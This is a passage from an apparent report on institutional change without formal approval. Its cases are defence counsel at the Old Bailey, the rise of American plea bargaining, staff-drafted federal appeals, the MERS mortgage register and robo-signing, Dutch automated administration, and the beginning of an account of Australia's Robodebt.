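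The historian John Langbein reconstructed the end of this system in *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial* (2003). His main source was the Old Bailey Sessions Papers, pamphlets that reported trials at London's principal criminal court. From the mid-1730s, they show lawyers questioning witnesses on behalf of people accused of felony. No statute had changed the rule, and the judges announced no new one. A judge allowed a lawyer to take part in a particular trial, and other judges did the same.

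Langbein had to infer why judges began to let defence lawyers cross-examine witnesses. Prosecutors had begun to use lawyers more often, which left the accused at a disadvantage. Parliament also paid rewards, commonly £40, for the conviction of robbers and burglars, and courts accepted evidence from accomplices who testified to avoid execution. Both practices encouraged false accusations. In 1732 a London crowd killed John Waller in the pillory after his conviction for accusing people falsely to collect rewards. Cross-examination by a lawyer offered some protection against witnesses like him.

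The judges tried to limit what they had allowed. A defence lawyer could question witnesses and argue points of law, but he could not address the jury about the facts. Langbein thinks this restriction was meant to keep the accused talking. It did not work well. Lawyers such as William Garrow, who became famous at the Old Bailey in the 1780s, put their case to the jury through the questions they asked. They also insisted that the prosecution prove its case before the accused had anything to answer. Prisoners who had lawyers increasingly said little, and many told the court they left their defence to counsel.

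The jury still gave the verdict, so the formal decision-maker remained the same. But lawyers gradually took over much of the accused's role, as well as the work of questioning witnesses and running the trial, which the judge had once largely done. The judges probably did not foresee this when they admitted the first few lawyers, since they kept forbidding speeches to the jury for a century.

The Sessions Papers are an incomplete record of this history. Publishers sold the early pamphlets as popular reading and heavily condensed most trials. Langbein checked them against notes that Dudley Ryder, Chief Justice of the King's Bench, took at Old Bailey trials in the 1750s. What the pamphlets reported was generally reliable, but they left out a great deal, including some of the lawyers. A mention of a defence lawyer is therefore good evidence that one was there, but the lack of a mention proves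 little. Fuller reporting later in the century could also make the rise of lawyers look steeper than it was.

The pamphlets also cover only London, and most prisoners had no lawyer. J. M. Beattie counted lawyers in the same reports and found that they defended a very small share of the accused before the 1780s and roughly a quarter to a third around 1800. The claim that the accused fell silent is strongest for the minority who had lawyers.

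In 1836 Parliament passed the Prisoners' Counsel Act, which gave everyone on trial for felony the right to a full defence by a lawyer, including a speech to the jury. Defence lawyers had by then been appearing in felony trials for a hundred years. Most of the judges reportedly opposed the bill, although earlier judges had begun the change it completed.

Barristers gained work, and accused people who could pay them gained a real chance to expose a lying witness, which was a considerable improvement where the penalty was death. Langbein is more critical, arguing that trials became contests each side tried to win, with nobody responsible for finding the truth, and that people with money had the advantage. He also sees the length of lawyer-run trials as one cause of American plea bargaining.

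This case bears on Capoccia's argument that visible practices are harder to change when connected rules treat them consistently. Felony trials were public, and anyone could buy a printed account of them, but publicity alone did not protect the rule against defence lawyers. Few connected rules matched it. Lawyers already appeared in civil cases and in trials for lesser offences, and Parliament had admitted them to treason trials in 1696. A judge who let a lawyer question a witness in a robbery trial was therefore allowing something already familiar from other trials.

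### Were the judges the approval gate?

An obvious objection is that judges approved all three changes, and they were arguably the competent authority because they made much of the common law themselves. The best support for this view comes from Klerman, who says that courts expanded their jurisdictions and created new procedures without asking permission from Parliament or anyone else, and calls this a defining characteristic of the common law. If this view is right, the cases show how a legal system normally developed, and no approval process failed.

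Slade's Case fits the objection best. Judges from rival courts heard full argument on a clear question, and everyone involved knew that wager of law was at stake. Yet the King's Bench had been allowing claims like Slade's for years, so the 1602 ruling belatedly ratified that court's practice. Still, the judges openly decided on the change as a whole, which did not happen in the other two cases.

The King's Bench used the Bill of Middlesex to hear debt cases by way of an imaginary trespass. The court could regulate its own procedure, but its authority to take over another court's work was much less clear. If the judges had had that authority, they could have declared that they would hear debt cases, without using a fiction. Maitland discusses a similar fiction in land law, where claimants sued in the name of an invented tenant called John Doe. He explains that the law already provided remedies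 for landowners, and a defendant could argue that he had an interest in keeping them. The fiction allowed the court to give plaintiffs a better procedure without openly ruling that defendants had lost the old one. Maine also describes legal fictions as concealing changes in the law.

The judges did not always take the lead either. John Try, in the preface to a book on court practice, complained that proceeding by original writ had "grown obsolete" through the "interest, wilfulness or ignorance" of some practitioners. The officers who devised the *ac etiam* clause also lived on fees. When officials earn more by allowing a change, their consent is weak evidence that they judged it on its merits.

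In the felony trials, the judges' authority is harder to dispute, and they did not profit from their approval in the same way. Each judge acted within his authority when he decided whether a particular lawyer could question a particular witness, but nobody ever decided whether lawyers should run criminal trials and the accused should fall silent. This matches the failure in which officials approve every part of a change and nobody reviews the result. No higher court could review it, because England had no comprehensive system of appeals until well into the nineteenth century.

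Parliament could have intervened at any time, since its statutes overrode the judges. It did so in 1661 and 1677, each time to correct a particular abuse. It did not decide on the practices themselves until 1832, 1833 and 1836, although they had begun centuries apart. In those years Parliament had just reformed its own elections and was abolishing many old legal arrangements. The timing suggests that it acted because legislators had become interested in law reform, and that how long a practice had lasted or how well it had worked mattered little.

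## Court statistics: guilty pleas and staff-written appeals in the United States

The English sources show that courts changed, but seldom how fast or how widely. American figures are better: historians have counted guilty pleas in nineteenth-century docket books, and the federal judiciary now publishes yearly tables of how its criminal cases and appeals end. These figures show two shifts in who does a court's work. Prosecutors and defendants now settle nearly all criminal cases that a jury could have heard, and most federal appeals end in an unpublished ruling, often one that a staff lawyer drafted.

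### How prosecutors came to set sentences

Article III of the US Constitution guarantees jury trials for all federal crimes except impeachments, and the Sixth Amendment of 1791 repeats the guarantee. Neither text has changed. Yet of the 82,042 defendants whose cases federal trial courts closed in the year to September 2025, only 1,324 (1.6 per cent) received a jury verdict, while 75,151 pleaded guilty, according to official U.S. Courts statistics. Most guilty pleas come from plea bargaining, which *Plea Bargaining and Its History* (Alschuler, 1979) defines as the exchange of official concessions for "the act of self-conviction". The concession is usually a lesser charge or a lighter sentence.

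Judges once discouraged guilty pleas of every kind. When a young man in Massachusetts pleaded guilty to rape and murder in 1804, the court told him he had no duty to do so and sent him back to prison to reconsider. When he repeated his plea, the judges questioned the sheriff and the jailer under oath about whether anyone had offered him hope of a pardon, and only then let the clerk record the plea. According to Alschuler, judges were cautious because they distrusted confessions, because the accused in England had no lawyer to advise them, and because the penalty for a felony was death.

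A plea bargain also requires someone who can promise the defendant a better result. In early Massachusetts, judges chose most sentences, so prosecutors usually had little to offer. Fisher (2000), in *Plea Bargaining's Triumph*, examined more than 4,000 cases, mostly from Middlesex County, and found two exceptions. The liquor laws set a fixed fine for almost every offence, so prosecutors could determine the punishment by choosing the charges. Murder carried a mandatory death penalty, so a prosecutor could save the defendant's life by accepting a plea to a lesser crime.

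County attorney Samuel Dana used the first of these powers in December 1808. He had charged Josiah Stevens with four counts of selling alcohol without a licence. Stevens agreed not to contest the case, and Dana dropped three counts. Stevens paid a fine of $6.67 and costs of $47.12. According to Fisher, legislators had unintentionally given prosecutors this power over sentences.

The legislature took this power away in the middle of the century, after discovering how prosecutors were using it. Prosecutors responded by placing liquor cases "on file", often in return for a guilty plea, which left the defendant convicted but without the sentence the statute required. This is a clear case of conversion, since prosecutors turned a filing procedure into a way of setting punishment. Fisher traces modern probation to this practice.

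Plea bargaining spread to other crimes in the last quarter of the nineteenth century, when judges began to take part. The same judges heard civil and criminal cases, and railways and streetcars were producing injury claims that took far longer to try than the debt cases that had once filled the civil docket. Judges could not easily force an injured passenger to settle, because juries set the damages, but they could offer a thief a shorter sentence for pleading guilty. By 1900 guilty pleas accounted for about 87 per cent of the criminal cases that Middlesex courts resolved.

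### Checking the early figures

Press accounts give even earlier dates for Boston. The lawyer Dan Canon wrote in the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, that guilty pleas decided more than half of the city's criminal cases by 1850 and 88 per cent by 1880. *Disappearing Juries* (Clair, 2023), a review of Canon's book, repeats both figures.

The 1850 figure has fair support. In 1824 only 11 per cent of defendants in the Boston Police Court pleaded guilty. Ferdinand, in *Boston's Criminal Courts*, coded about 39,000 cases from that court and the city's main trial court, and found bargaining over breaches of city ordinances from 1834. Bargaining spread to prostitution in 1838, drunkenness and larceny in 1842, liquor sales in 1844 and fraud in 1850. *Lawyering in an Age of Popular Politics* (2001) attributes most of Boston's criminal convictions by mid-century to negotiated pleas. That is a weaker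 claim than Canon's, because a share of convictions leaves out defendants whom the courts acquitted or released.

The 1880 figure is doubtful because Ferdinand's data stop in 1850 and Fisher's similar percentage comes from a neighbouring county about 20 years later. Canon and Fisher also disagree about how the Massachusetts legislature reacted to a prosecutor's bargains in liquor cases. Canon reports that it approved of them in 1845, whereas Fisher says legislators reacted sourly and removed the power to make them. Both may be right, since a legislature can clear one official of wrongdoing and later change the law he relied on.

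Defendants can plead guilty without a bargain. Fisher found that, outside liquor cases, guilty pleas in Middlesex became less common during the first half of the nineteenth century. He thinks the early pleas came from defendants without lawyers who saw no hope of winning, and that more defendants went to trial as lawyers became available. Ferdinand has stronger evidence for bargaining than a rising plea rate alone. In prostitution cases, for example, pleading guilty brought little advantage until most defendants did it, and lighter sentences then became common.

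New York's figures cover a longer period. In Manhattan and Brooklyn, guilty pleas produced 15 per cent of felony convictions in 1839, 45 per cent in 1849, 70 per cent in 1859, 75 per cent in 1869 and 80 per cent in 1879. By 1926 the share had reached 90 per cent. These figures fit McConville's view in *The Origins of the Institutionalised Guilty Plea in the United States* that the guilty plea was dominant by 1860. Alschuler says bargaining emerged as a significant practice after the Civil War, which ended in 1865. He knew of four earlier signs of it, in England and Massachusetts, but they seemed isolated to him. He read New York's rising figures as evidence that attitudes to the guilty plea were changing.

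### Appeals courts that refused their approval

The earliest American plea-bargain appeal that Alschuler found dates from 1865. A Tennessee prosecutor had dropped eight gambling charges against a man who pleaded guilty to two others while protesting his innocence. The state's supreme court ordered a trial, holding that no "deceit or device" could defeat the constitutional right to one. In 1877 Wisconsin's supreme court found such an agreement hardly distinguishable from "a direct sale of justice". Judges in Michigan suspected prosecutors of bargaining to save themselves trouble, and judges in Louisiana feared that innocent people would accept a minor conviction to avoid the risk of a serious one.

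Appeals judges therefore had the power to approve or reject plea bargains, and they mostly rejected them. But they could rule only on cases that somebody brought to them, and when both sides had kept a bargain, neither had much reason to appeal. Alschuler also blames corruption in the city courts. In 1914 a New York defence lawyer who had a financial arrangement with a magistrate was reportedly selling sentences on the street outside the Night Court, at $300 for ten days in jail or $150 for thirty.

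Outsiders learned the scale of the practice in the 1920s, when states and cities commissioned surveys of their criminal courts. Guilty pleas made up 85 per cent of felony convictions in Chicago and 90 per cent in Minneapolis. Investigators in Virginia concluded that the usual case was now decided "not by the court, but by the commonwealth's attorney", the state's name for a local prosecutor. In this report's terms, they thought the effective decision-maker had changed.

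Some evidence suggests that results changed too. As guilty pleas rose in Virginia between 1917 and 1927, the proportions of defendants convicted at trial and acquitted at trial both fell, and the fall in acquittals accounted for about 30 per cent of the shift. Alschuler infers that a substantial minority of the additional people who pleaded guilty would have won at trial. He admits that overworked prosecutors may instead have stopped bringing their weakest cases.

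The US Supreme Court came close to ruling on plea bargaining in 1958. A panel of federal appeals judges had declared it unlawful, the full appeals court had reversed them, and the defendant asked the Supreme Court to decide. The Justice Department then conceded the case on a narrow procedural point, which let the court dispose of it without ruling on whether plea bargaining was lawful. Alschuler suspects that the government may have feared losing. The court turned down several later chances to consider the issue.

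The Supreme Court finally approved the encouragement of guilty pleas in *Brady v. United States* in 1970. Robert Brady had pleaded guilty to kidnapping under a statute that allowed a death sentence only if a jury recommended it, so his plea removed the risk of execution. The court held that a plea could be voluntary even if fear of a heavier penalty had prompted it, and described the encouragement of guilty pleas as "inherent in the criminal law and its administration". Brady's case concerned the statute more than any deal with a prosecutor, but a year later the court praised plea negotiations directly. In 1978 it upheld a life sentence for Paul Hayes, who had passed a bad cheque for $88.30. After Hayes refused an offer of five years, the prosecutor had carried out a threat to charge him as a habitual offender.

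This ratification came 162 years after Dana's bargain with Stevens, and by then a refusal would have been extremely expensive. Chief Justice Warren Burger estimated in 1970, as *In the Shadows* recounts, that a 10 per cent reduction in guilty pleas would require twice the courtrooms, judges and other resources. If nine defendants in ten plead guilty, one more trial in every ten cases doubles the number of trials. The federal courts have since become more dependent on pleas. In 2025 the number of trials would have doubled if only about 2 per cent of those who pleaded guilty had refused.

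### The federal series and its causes

Alschuler's figures for the federal courts begin in 1908, and *Criminal Defendants Disposed of, by Method of Disposition* (U.S. Courts, 2024) gives comparable figures from 1990. The percentages below are shares of convictions. The right-hand column counts all defendants who received a jury verdict, including those acquitted.

| Year | Convictions by guilty plea | Defendants tried by jury |
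|---|---|---|
| 1908 | about 50% | not given |
| 1916 | 72% | not given |
| 1925 | almost 90% | not given |
| 1990 | 86.6% | 6,181 |
| 1995 | 92.2% | 3,816 |
| 2005 | 95.7% | 3,385 |
| 2015 | 97.5% | 1,854 |
| 2025 | 98.2% | 1,324 |

Between 1990 and 2025, the number of defendants rose by 45 per cent, while the number tried by juries fell by 79 per cent. Juries acquitted 971 people in 1990 and 135 in 2025.

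The mix of crimes has a small effect on the overall rate of guilty pleas. In *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*, the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which sets guidelines for federal judges, reports that 99.7 per cent of people sentenced for immigration offences in 2025 had pleaded guilty, compared with 74.8 per cent for murder. Immigration cases made up more than a third of the total, but the rate among everyone else sentenced was still 96.4 per cent.

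These counts show when the change happened, but not why. Crowded dockets are the usual explanation, and Fisher's evidence about civil cases supports it for Massachusetts. But it does not fit the federal courts, where guilty pleas jumped to 72 per cent of convictions in 1916, a year in which the number of cases fell. Prohibition later brought a surge in liquor prosecutions, which made it difficult to go back to trials, but prosecutors had already changed their habits by then.

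Langbein, in *Understanding the Short History of Plea Bargaining*, argues that plea bargaining arose because lawyers and rules of evidence made jury trials too slow for routine use. An English court in the eighteenth century could try 12 to 20 cases a day, so nobody needed to bargain. By 1968 an average felony jury trial in Los Angeles took 7.2 days. Langbein's argument explains well why bargaining is hard to give up, but less well how it began. One American felony court was still completing half a dozen jury trials a day in the 1890s, when guilty pleas already produced about four fifths of felony convictions in Manhattan and Brooklyn.

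In Canon's view, the rich used plea bargaining to convict troublesome workers without risking a sympathetic jury. Ferdinand's data fit this view poorly. Bargaining in Boston began with breaches of city ordinances, which were common offences among businessmen, and he thinks the courts turned to it because these defendants could afford to fight every charge. Fisher attributes the change to the people in the courtroom who gained from it, rather than to broad social causes. Prosecutors saved work and avoided losing, and judges saved time and avoided being reversed by a higher court.

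For the decades since 1980, deliberate legislation is a serious alternative to any explanation based on unapproved change. Congress passed mandatory minimum sentences and created the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which took effect in 1987 and sharply limited judges' discretion. The choice of charge then largely fixed the punishment, as it had under the Massachusetts liquor laws. The gap between a plea offer and the sentence after trial could be very large. *Plea Bargaining's Uncertainty Problem* (Bellin, 2023) describes Weldon Angelos, who refused an offer of 15 years on drug and gun charges and received 55.

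The timing partly supports this explanation. Jury trials fell by 38 per cent between 1990 and 1995, soon after the guidelines came in. But *The Vanishing Criminal Jury Trial* (Conrad and Clements, 2018) found that the number of defendants tried by juries fell by another 47 per cent between 2006 and 2016, after the Supreme Court had made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Robert Conrad, a federal judge in North Carolina, presided over 46 criminal trials in the roughly two and a half years from June 2005. In 2015 and 2016 he held two criminal jury trials a year. He and Clements point to changes in prosecution policy and in lawyers' expectations, but accept that nobody can prove direct causation.

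Some state legislators passed criminal laws knowing that prosecutors would bargain over them. In *Efficient or Unjust?* (2023), a round table in the journal Judicature, the law professor Carissa Byrne Hessick described her study of state legislatures. Witnesses sometimes assured lawmakers that they could safely pass an overbroad criminal statute because prosecutors would use their discretion in bargaining. In those cases the legislature approved harsh penalties in the expectation that prosecutors would trade them away, but it did not vote on whether trials should nearly disappear.

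### Alaska's attempt to close the gate

In 1975 Alaska's attorney general, Avrum Gross, banned plea bargaining by the state's prosecutors. They could no longer reduce charges or recommend a sentence in return for a guilty plea, and he told them to reject weak cases at the start. The ban could cover the whole state because Alaska's local prosecutors work for the attorney general, whereas most states elect theirs. Because it was an instruction to staff rather than a statute, a later attorney general could relax it without anyone's approval.

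Defendants kept pleading guilty at almost the same rate, according to Bellin, and sentences became more severe. The Alaska Judicial Council, a state body that evaluated the policy, found that sentences increased mainly for less serious crimes. The courts did not collapse under a backlog, as many had feared they would. Canon reports that cases moved faster for a time, partly because prosecutors spent the hours once taken up by haggling reading files instead, and dropped cases that looked unsound.

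Accounts conflict on how long the ban lasted. Bellin writes that the state enforced it for a short time, while Canon says it lasted a decade. The Judicial Council's second evaluation, in 1991, largely reconciles the two. It reported that bargaining over charges had become common again by the mid-1980s, but that prosecutors avoided deals over sentences for longer.

A late ban can change how officials behave without restoring the older institution, as happened in Alaska. Prosecutors there stopped offering plea bargains for several years, but the cases did not go back to juries. Defendants may still have expected judges to be more lenient if they pleaded guilty. Hessick notes that judges punished people for insisting on trial even before prosecutors began making offers, and an order to prosecutors does not stop judges from doing this. In California, voters banned bargaining over serious felonies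 in 1982, but Bellin writes that prosecutors typically disregard such prohibitions.

Philadelphia had more success with short trials before a judge alone, which its courts pressed defendants to accept in the early 1980s. More than half of all defendants went to trial, while 44 per cent pleaded guilty. These were real trials, and some ended in acquittal. But the city preserved trials largely by replacing juries with judges, since defendants who insisted on a jury and lost could expect a heavier sentence.

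Not every plea bargain is unjust. Bellin argues that critics blame bargaining for harm caused by severe laws, long detention before trial and poor defence lawyers. John Flynn, the district attorney in Buffalo, New York, told the Judicature round table about a man who faced 15 years to life for possessing a gun because he had two earlier convictions. Flynn thought that sentence ridiculous and offered a plea to a much lesser charge. Under the statute only a court could sentence the man, but his shorter term depended on the prosecutor's view of what was fair.

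### Appeals that staff lawyers draft

Plea bargaining moved decisions out of the courtroom, while in federal appeals the work moved from judges to the lawyers they employ. A panel of three judges decides an ordinary appeal. Traditionally, the judges read both sides' written arguments, called briefs, heard the lawyers in court and then issued an opinion signed by one of them. Such an opinion binds later panels of the same court.

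Federal appeals courts now decide most appeals without oral argument. In the year to September 2025 the regional courts ruled on the merits of 24,318 appeals and heard argument in 23.8 per cent of them, according to U.S. Courts. The share ranged from about half in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, to a tenth in the Third, which includes Pennsylvania. U.S. Courts also reports that judges left 85.9 per cent of the rulings unpublished. Unpublished rulings generally do not bind later panels, although anyone can read them online and federal rules let lawyers cite any issued since 2007.

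The change began with a shortage of judges. Federal appeals rose from about 4,000 in 1960 to about 40,000 in 1990, while Congress increased appeals judgeships from 68 to 167. In 1964 the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policymaking body, urged judges to publish only opinions of general value as precedent. In 1968 the Fifth Circuit, in the South, started sorting its appeals so that it could decide the simpler ones without oral argument. In the 1970s appeals courts began hiring central staff attorneys, who work for the court as a whole. Congress authorized these positions by statute in 1982, when they were already established in the courts.

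The details differ between circuits, but a routine appeal now often proceeds like this.

1. A staff attorney reads the briefs and estimates how difficult the appeal is.
2. If it looks simple, the court puts it on a track without oral argument. Many appeals from prisoners and other people without lawyers go this way.
3. A staff attorney writes a memorandum on the case and often a draft ruling.
4. Three judges receive the draft, either one after another or at a meeting where they deal with many appeals in a day. Any of them can change it or send the case for full argument.
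5. If all three agree, the court issues the ruling, usually unsigned and unpublished.

According to figures from U.S. Courts, the share of unpublished rulings was already 68 per cent in 1990 and rose to 76 per cent by 1995. It has changed little lately, from 86.4 per cent in 2023 to 85.6 per cent in 2024. The number of traditional signed opinions published by appeals courts also fell, from 5,942 in 1990 to 3,253 in 2025, although the courts decided more appeals in 2025.

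The official tables sort rulings by whether the court published them and whether a judge signed them, but do not record who wrote the draft. The 85.9 per cent figure therefore does not measure the share that staff attorneys wrote. Judges and their personal assistants, known as law clerks, write some of the unpublished rulings, and law clerks also draft many of the published ones.

The law clerk is an older example of the same development. Justice Horace Gray brought a young law graduate to the Supreme Court in 1882 and paid him with his own money. Four years later Congress agreed to pay for an assistant for each justice, but called the post a "stenographic clerk", someone who takes dictation. Appeals judges got clerks in 1930. Today many clerks write the first drafts of opinions issued under a judge's name.

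The law professors William Richman and William Reynolds attacked this arrangement in *Elitism, Expediency, and the New Certiorari* (1996). Federal law gives the losing side a right to appeal, but they argued that the courts had quietly turned it into something closer to a request for a judge's attention. They said litigants with money and good lawyers still received argument and a reasoned opinion, while staff handled the appeals of prisoners and people claiming disability benefits. They also thought the shortcuts hid the problem, because without a hearing or a full opinion nobody outside the court could tell whether a judge had studied the case. They wanted Congress to appoint many more judges, and criticised the judges who opposed this.

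The Supreme Court is unlikely to catch the appeals courts' mistakes. It decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), so the appeals court's decision is final for nearly everyone.

Judges answer that drafting is different from deciding. Many appeals raise a single point that earlier cases have settled, and three judges must still approve the result. Alex Kozinski and Stephen Reinhardt, two judges of the Ninth Circuit in the West who often disagreed about the law, defended the system in *Please Don't Cite This!* (2000). They admitted that law clerks and staff attorneys wrote many unpublished rulings and that judges edited them lightly. They explained that judges concentrated on reaching the right outcome in these cases and saved their time for opinions that would bind other people. For that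 reason, they did not want lawyers to cite the unpublished rulings.

Richard Posner, a prominent judge of the Seventh Circuit in Chicago, came to think that staff attorneys' memoranda treated people without lawyers badly. He offered to review the memoranda himself before they went to his colleagues. The court declined, and he retired in 2017. Diane Wood, the chief judge, replied that no other judge on the court shared his view of the staff attorneys, and that their work was as good as that of the judges' own clerks.

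Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the published record, because a low override rate would fit either account, as with the invented judge's rent orders. A court could test this by having a second attorney draft some appeals independently and checking whether the judges' votes followed the draft they received. It would at least need to keep the original drafts and record each override, neither of which appears in the official tables.

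This system's growth resembles the failure in which competent bodies approve each part and nobody reviews the whole. The Judicial Conference encouraged selective publication, each court chose its own tracks, and Congress authorised the staff. Richman and Reynolds essentially complain that no one with power over the whole system ever asked whether a right of appeal should usually mean a staff lawyer's draft and three judges' signatures.

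Staff drafting is also the closest human precedent for machine drafting, which some judges have begun to try. The rule on oral argument lets a court skip it only if three judges agree that it is unnecessary, and the publication policies cover what happens to a finished ruling. Neither specifies who writes the draft. A court that used a program instead of staff attorneys to write drafts would still comply with both, and its judges could defend the change as Kozinski and Reinhardt defended staff drafting, by pointing out that judges still decide the outcome.

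## Inquiries and lawsuits: automated mortgage records and welfare decisions

Prosecutors and staff lawyers changed American courts without machines, but computers were central to three later cases: a private register of American mortgages, an Australian programme for recovering welfare payments, and a Michigan system that accused unemployed people of fraud.

Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from lawsuits and official inquiries, which can force people to hand over papers that historians might otherwise never see. The Australian inquiry obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). But lawsuits and inquiries happen only after something has visibly gone wrong, so this evidence leaves out offices that automated their decisions quietly and well.

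### A private register of mortgages

American counties have kept public records of land ownership and mortgages since the country's founding. A home buyer who takes out a loan signs a promissory note, which is a promise to repay the money, and a mortgage, which gives the lender a claim on the house if the borrower fails to pay. When one bank sold a loan to another, it typically recorded an "assignment" of the mortgage in the county land records, according to *What is MERS*, from the legal publisher Nolo.

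By the 1990s banks were bundling home loans and selling them to investors, so one loan might change hands several times. Moving the papers by hand and by post slowed these sales, and counties charged a fee for each recorded assignment. In 1993 an industry task force published a white paper that proposed getting rid of assignments, according to the wiki SourceWatch. Mortgage bankers then created the company Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems, or MERS.

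1. The borrower signs a mortgage that names MERS as the mortgagee, the party that holds the claim on the house. MERS lends no money and acts on behalf of the lender and anyone who later buys the loan.
2. The county records the mortgage under MERS's name.
3. The lender sells the loan, and the parties enter the sale in MERS's private database. They record nothing at the county, because MERS is still the mortgagee.
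4. If the borrower stops paying, MERS either assigns the mortgage to the company that wants to foreclose or, until 2011, could foreclose in its own name.

R. K. Arnold, the head of MERS, told a US Senate committee that registering a loan cost a single fee of $6.95. If a county charged $30 for each assignment, four sales of the same loan would have cost $120 under the old system. Arnold (2010) also said that Wells Fargo and JP Morgan Chase registered only part of their business. They required registration for loans they bought from others, but it was of little use for loans they made themselves because they kept servicing most of those.

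MERS eventually held records on half of American home mortgages, according to Woolley and Herzog's *MERS*. Other estimates from around the 2008 financial crisis were closer to 60 per cent. The county record for each of these loans still gave the mortgage legal priority over later claims, but it no longer showed who had bought the loan.

The law professor Christopher Peterson described this as a switch "from democracy in real-property recording to oligarchy in real-property recording". He argued, as quoted in Naked Capitalism's *MERS, the law, and the State* (2012), that voters elect the county clerks who keep land records, whereas the industry runs MERS. MERS's own *About us* is more favourable. It says that homeowners can now look up the investor who owns their loan for free, which they could not do before, and that local governments use the database to find out who is responsible for an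 empty house.

In 2001 Edward Romaine, the clerk of Suffolk County, New York, tried to block MERS by refusing to accept mortgages that named it. The company sued, and in 2006 the state's highest court ordered him to record them. The court reasoned that a clerk's job was to accept documents in proper form, not to judge the arrangement behind them, so the official who saw every document had no power to refuse the system as a whole.

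### Mass-signed foreclosure papers

After house prices fell, lenders foreclosed on very large numbers of borrowers. In many states a lender had to go to court, where an employee swore in writing that he had personally checked the loan and the amount owed. In 2010 a lawyer for a homeowner in Maine questioned an employee of GMAC Mortgage under oath. He admitted that he signed thousands of these documents a month without checking what they said. Press accounts put the number at about 10,000, which left him roughly one minute for each.

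Journalists called the practice robo-signing, although people signed the papers. As with the invented judge's rent orders, a signature no longer showed that anyone had read the file. According to Liddell and Liddell (2013), press reports in the second half of 2010 showed that some of the country's largest mortgage companies had used the same firm to process foreclosure papers.

Because nobody had recorded the sales of a loan as they happened, the company that wanted to foreclose often needed a new assignment from MERS. MERS had few staff of its own, so it let thousands of its members' employees sign as its officers, and an employee of the foreclosing company could sign the mortgage over to his own employer in MERS's name. These assignments contributed to the problem, but lenders also mass-produced sworn statements for loans that had never been in the MERS database, so the volume of foreclosures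 and the wish to save labour explain much of the scandal without MERS.

Regulators acted more firmly against robo-signing than against the MERS register. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. MERS had already changed its rules in 2011 to stop members from foreclosing in its name, and it stayed in business.

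### How courts came to accept MERS

Judges first had to decide what role MERS played in a mortgage. In a 2009 Kansas Supreme Court case, a lender had foreclosed on a house without notifying MERS, which was named as mortgagee on a second mortgage on the same house. MERS asked to have the case reopened, but the court refused, partly because MERS had lent nothing and had shown no interest of its own to protect. The court compared its role to that of a straw man. Critics overstated the decision. Naked Capitalism reproduced an article reporting that Kansas had denied MERS the right to foreclose, and quoting an unnamed New York judge who thought every MERS mortgage was probably "defective, a piece of crap".

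Washington's Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that MERS could not be the beneficiary of a deed of trust, the state's usual form of mortgage, if it had never held the promissory note. Massachusetts's highest court had taken a stricter position on missing paperwork in general in January 2011, when it held that two banks had not validly foreclosed because their documents did not show that they held the mortgages at the time.

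The legal defence of MERS was that the old law did not require the same name on the note and the mortgage. Mondaq's *The Myths And Merits Of MERS* argues that the two documents do different jobs, so one party can own the debt while another holds the mortgage on its behalf. Minnesota's highest court accepted a version of this argument in 2009, and a federal appeals court applying Massachusetts law did so in 2013. Between 2013 and 2015, several federal appeals courts also ruled against counties that had sued for lost recording fees, holding that state law allowed buyers of loans to record assignments but did not require them to.

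Those rulings suggest that MERS mostly needed no approval. It grew by using an option the law had always offered, but for tens of millions of loans. Legislators who did act tended to act late. In 2004, several years after the register had started, Minnesota passed a statute that let companies such as MERS record documents while acting for unnamed loan owners. This was a milder case of late ratification than the Supreme Court's approval of plea bargaining, because the legislature acted before the foreclosure crisis and could still have refused without intolerable disruption. By 2012, a court that rejected MERS outright would have cast doubt on about half the country's mortgages.

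The members of MERS also resemble the symbionts in Mahoney and Thelen's theory. They needed the county records, because a recorded mortgage binds later buyers of the house, and they had no reason to try to abolish a public system that protected their claims while they avoided most of its fees.

### From officials at desks to system designers

MERS kept records while people still decided whether to foreclose, but in welfare offices computers took over decisions about individuals, starting long before modern AI. The standard account, from the Netherlands, is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002). Bovens and Zouridis started from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, a public employee who deals with citizens directly and has considerable freedom in applying the rules. They argued that in large offices handling thousands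 of similar cases, this freedom had moved to the people who designed the computer systems.

Their main example is Dutch student grants. Officials once decided each application personally, sometimes arbitrarily. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education.

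Computers came in during the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Printing standard decisions required standard categories, which in turn required officials to collect standard information, so each automated step forced the office to formalise the step before it. By the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal. In practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, officials "merely pressed a button", although they were still formally responsible.

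In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials. A person assessed an application only if the student objected. This sequence is close to what the theories of gradual change predict, with small technical steps over about twenty years followed by a statute that confirmed the result.

Until 1990, traffic offences in the Netherlands were criminal matters, and a police officer, a prosecutor and finally a judge could each consider the circumstances. That year, a new legal regime moved them into administrative law, and a new computer system started at the same time. Cameras photographed the number plates of speeding cars, and a central agency sent out fines without human intervention. The change was as thorough as the one in student grants, but legislators authorised it openly at the start rather than changing the law afterwards.

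Bovens and Zouridis did not think the change was bad on the whole. A computer does not check whether an applicant came by car, and research on comparable offices had found that legal quality rose when software fully supported decisions. But they worried about who checked the designers, who have to turn vague terms in a statute into precise instructions that then apply to everyone. The designers of the student grant system did this with the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation.

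The student grant case is useful because it didn't come from a scandal or formal inquiry. Students complained about the service, and staff found the work dull, but the agency kept running and later automated further. The case is closer than those below to the uneventful successes that inquiries miss. However, Bovens and Zouridis chose only two offices, and they expected the pattern mainly where laws follow an "if this, then that" structure and one central body handles many cases.

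### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's welfare agency pays income support every fortnight, and recipients report what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds figures for the whole year. From 2015 to 2019, a programme commonly known as Robodebt compared the two. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The computer divided a person's annual pay by the number of fortnights in a year and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove that the reported figure was right, and demanded money back if they didn't.

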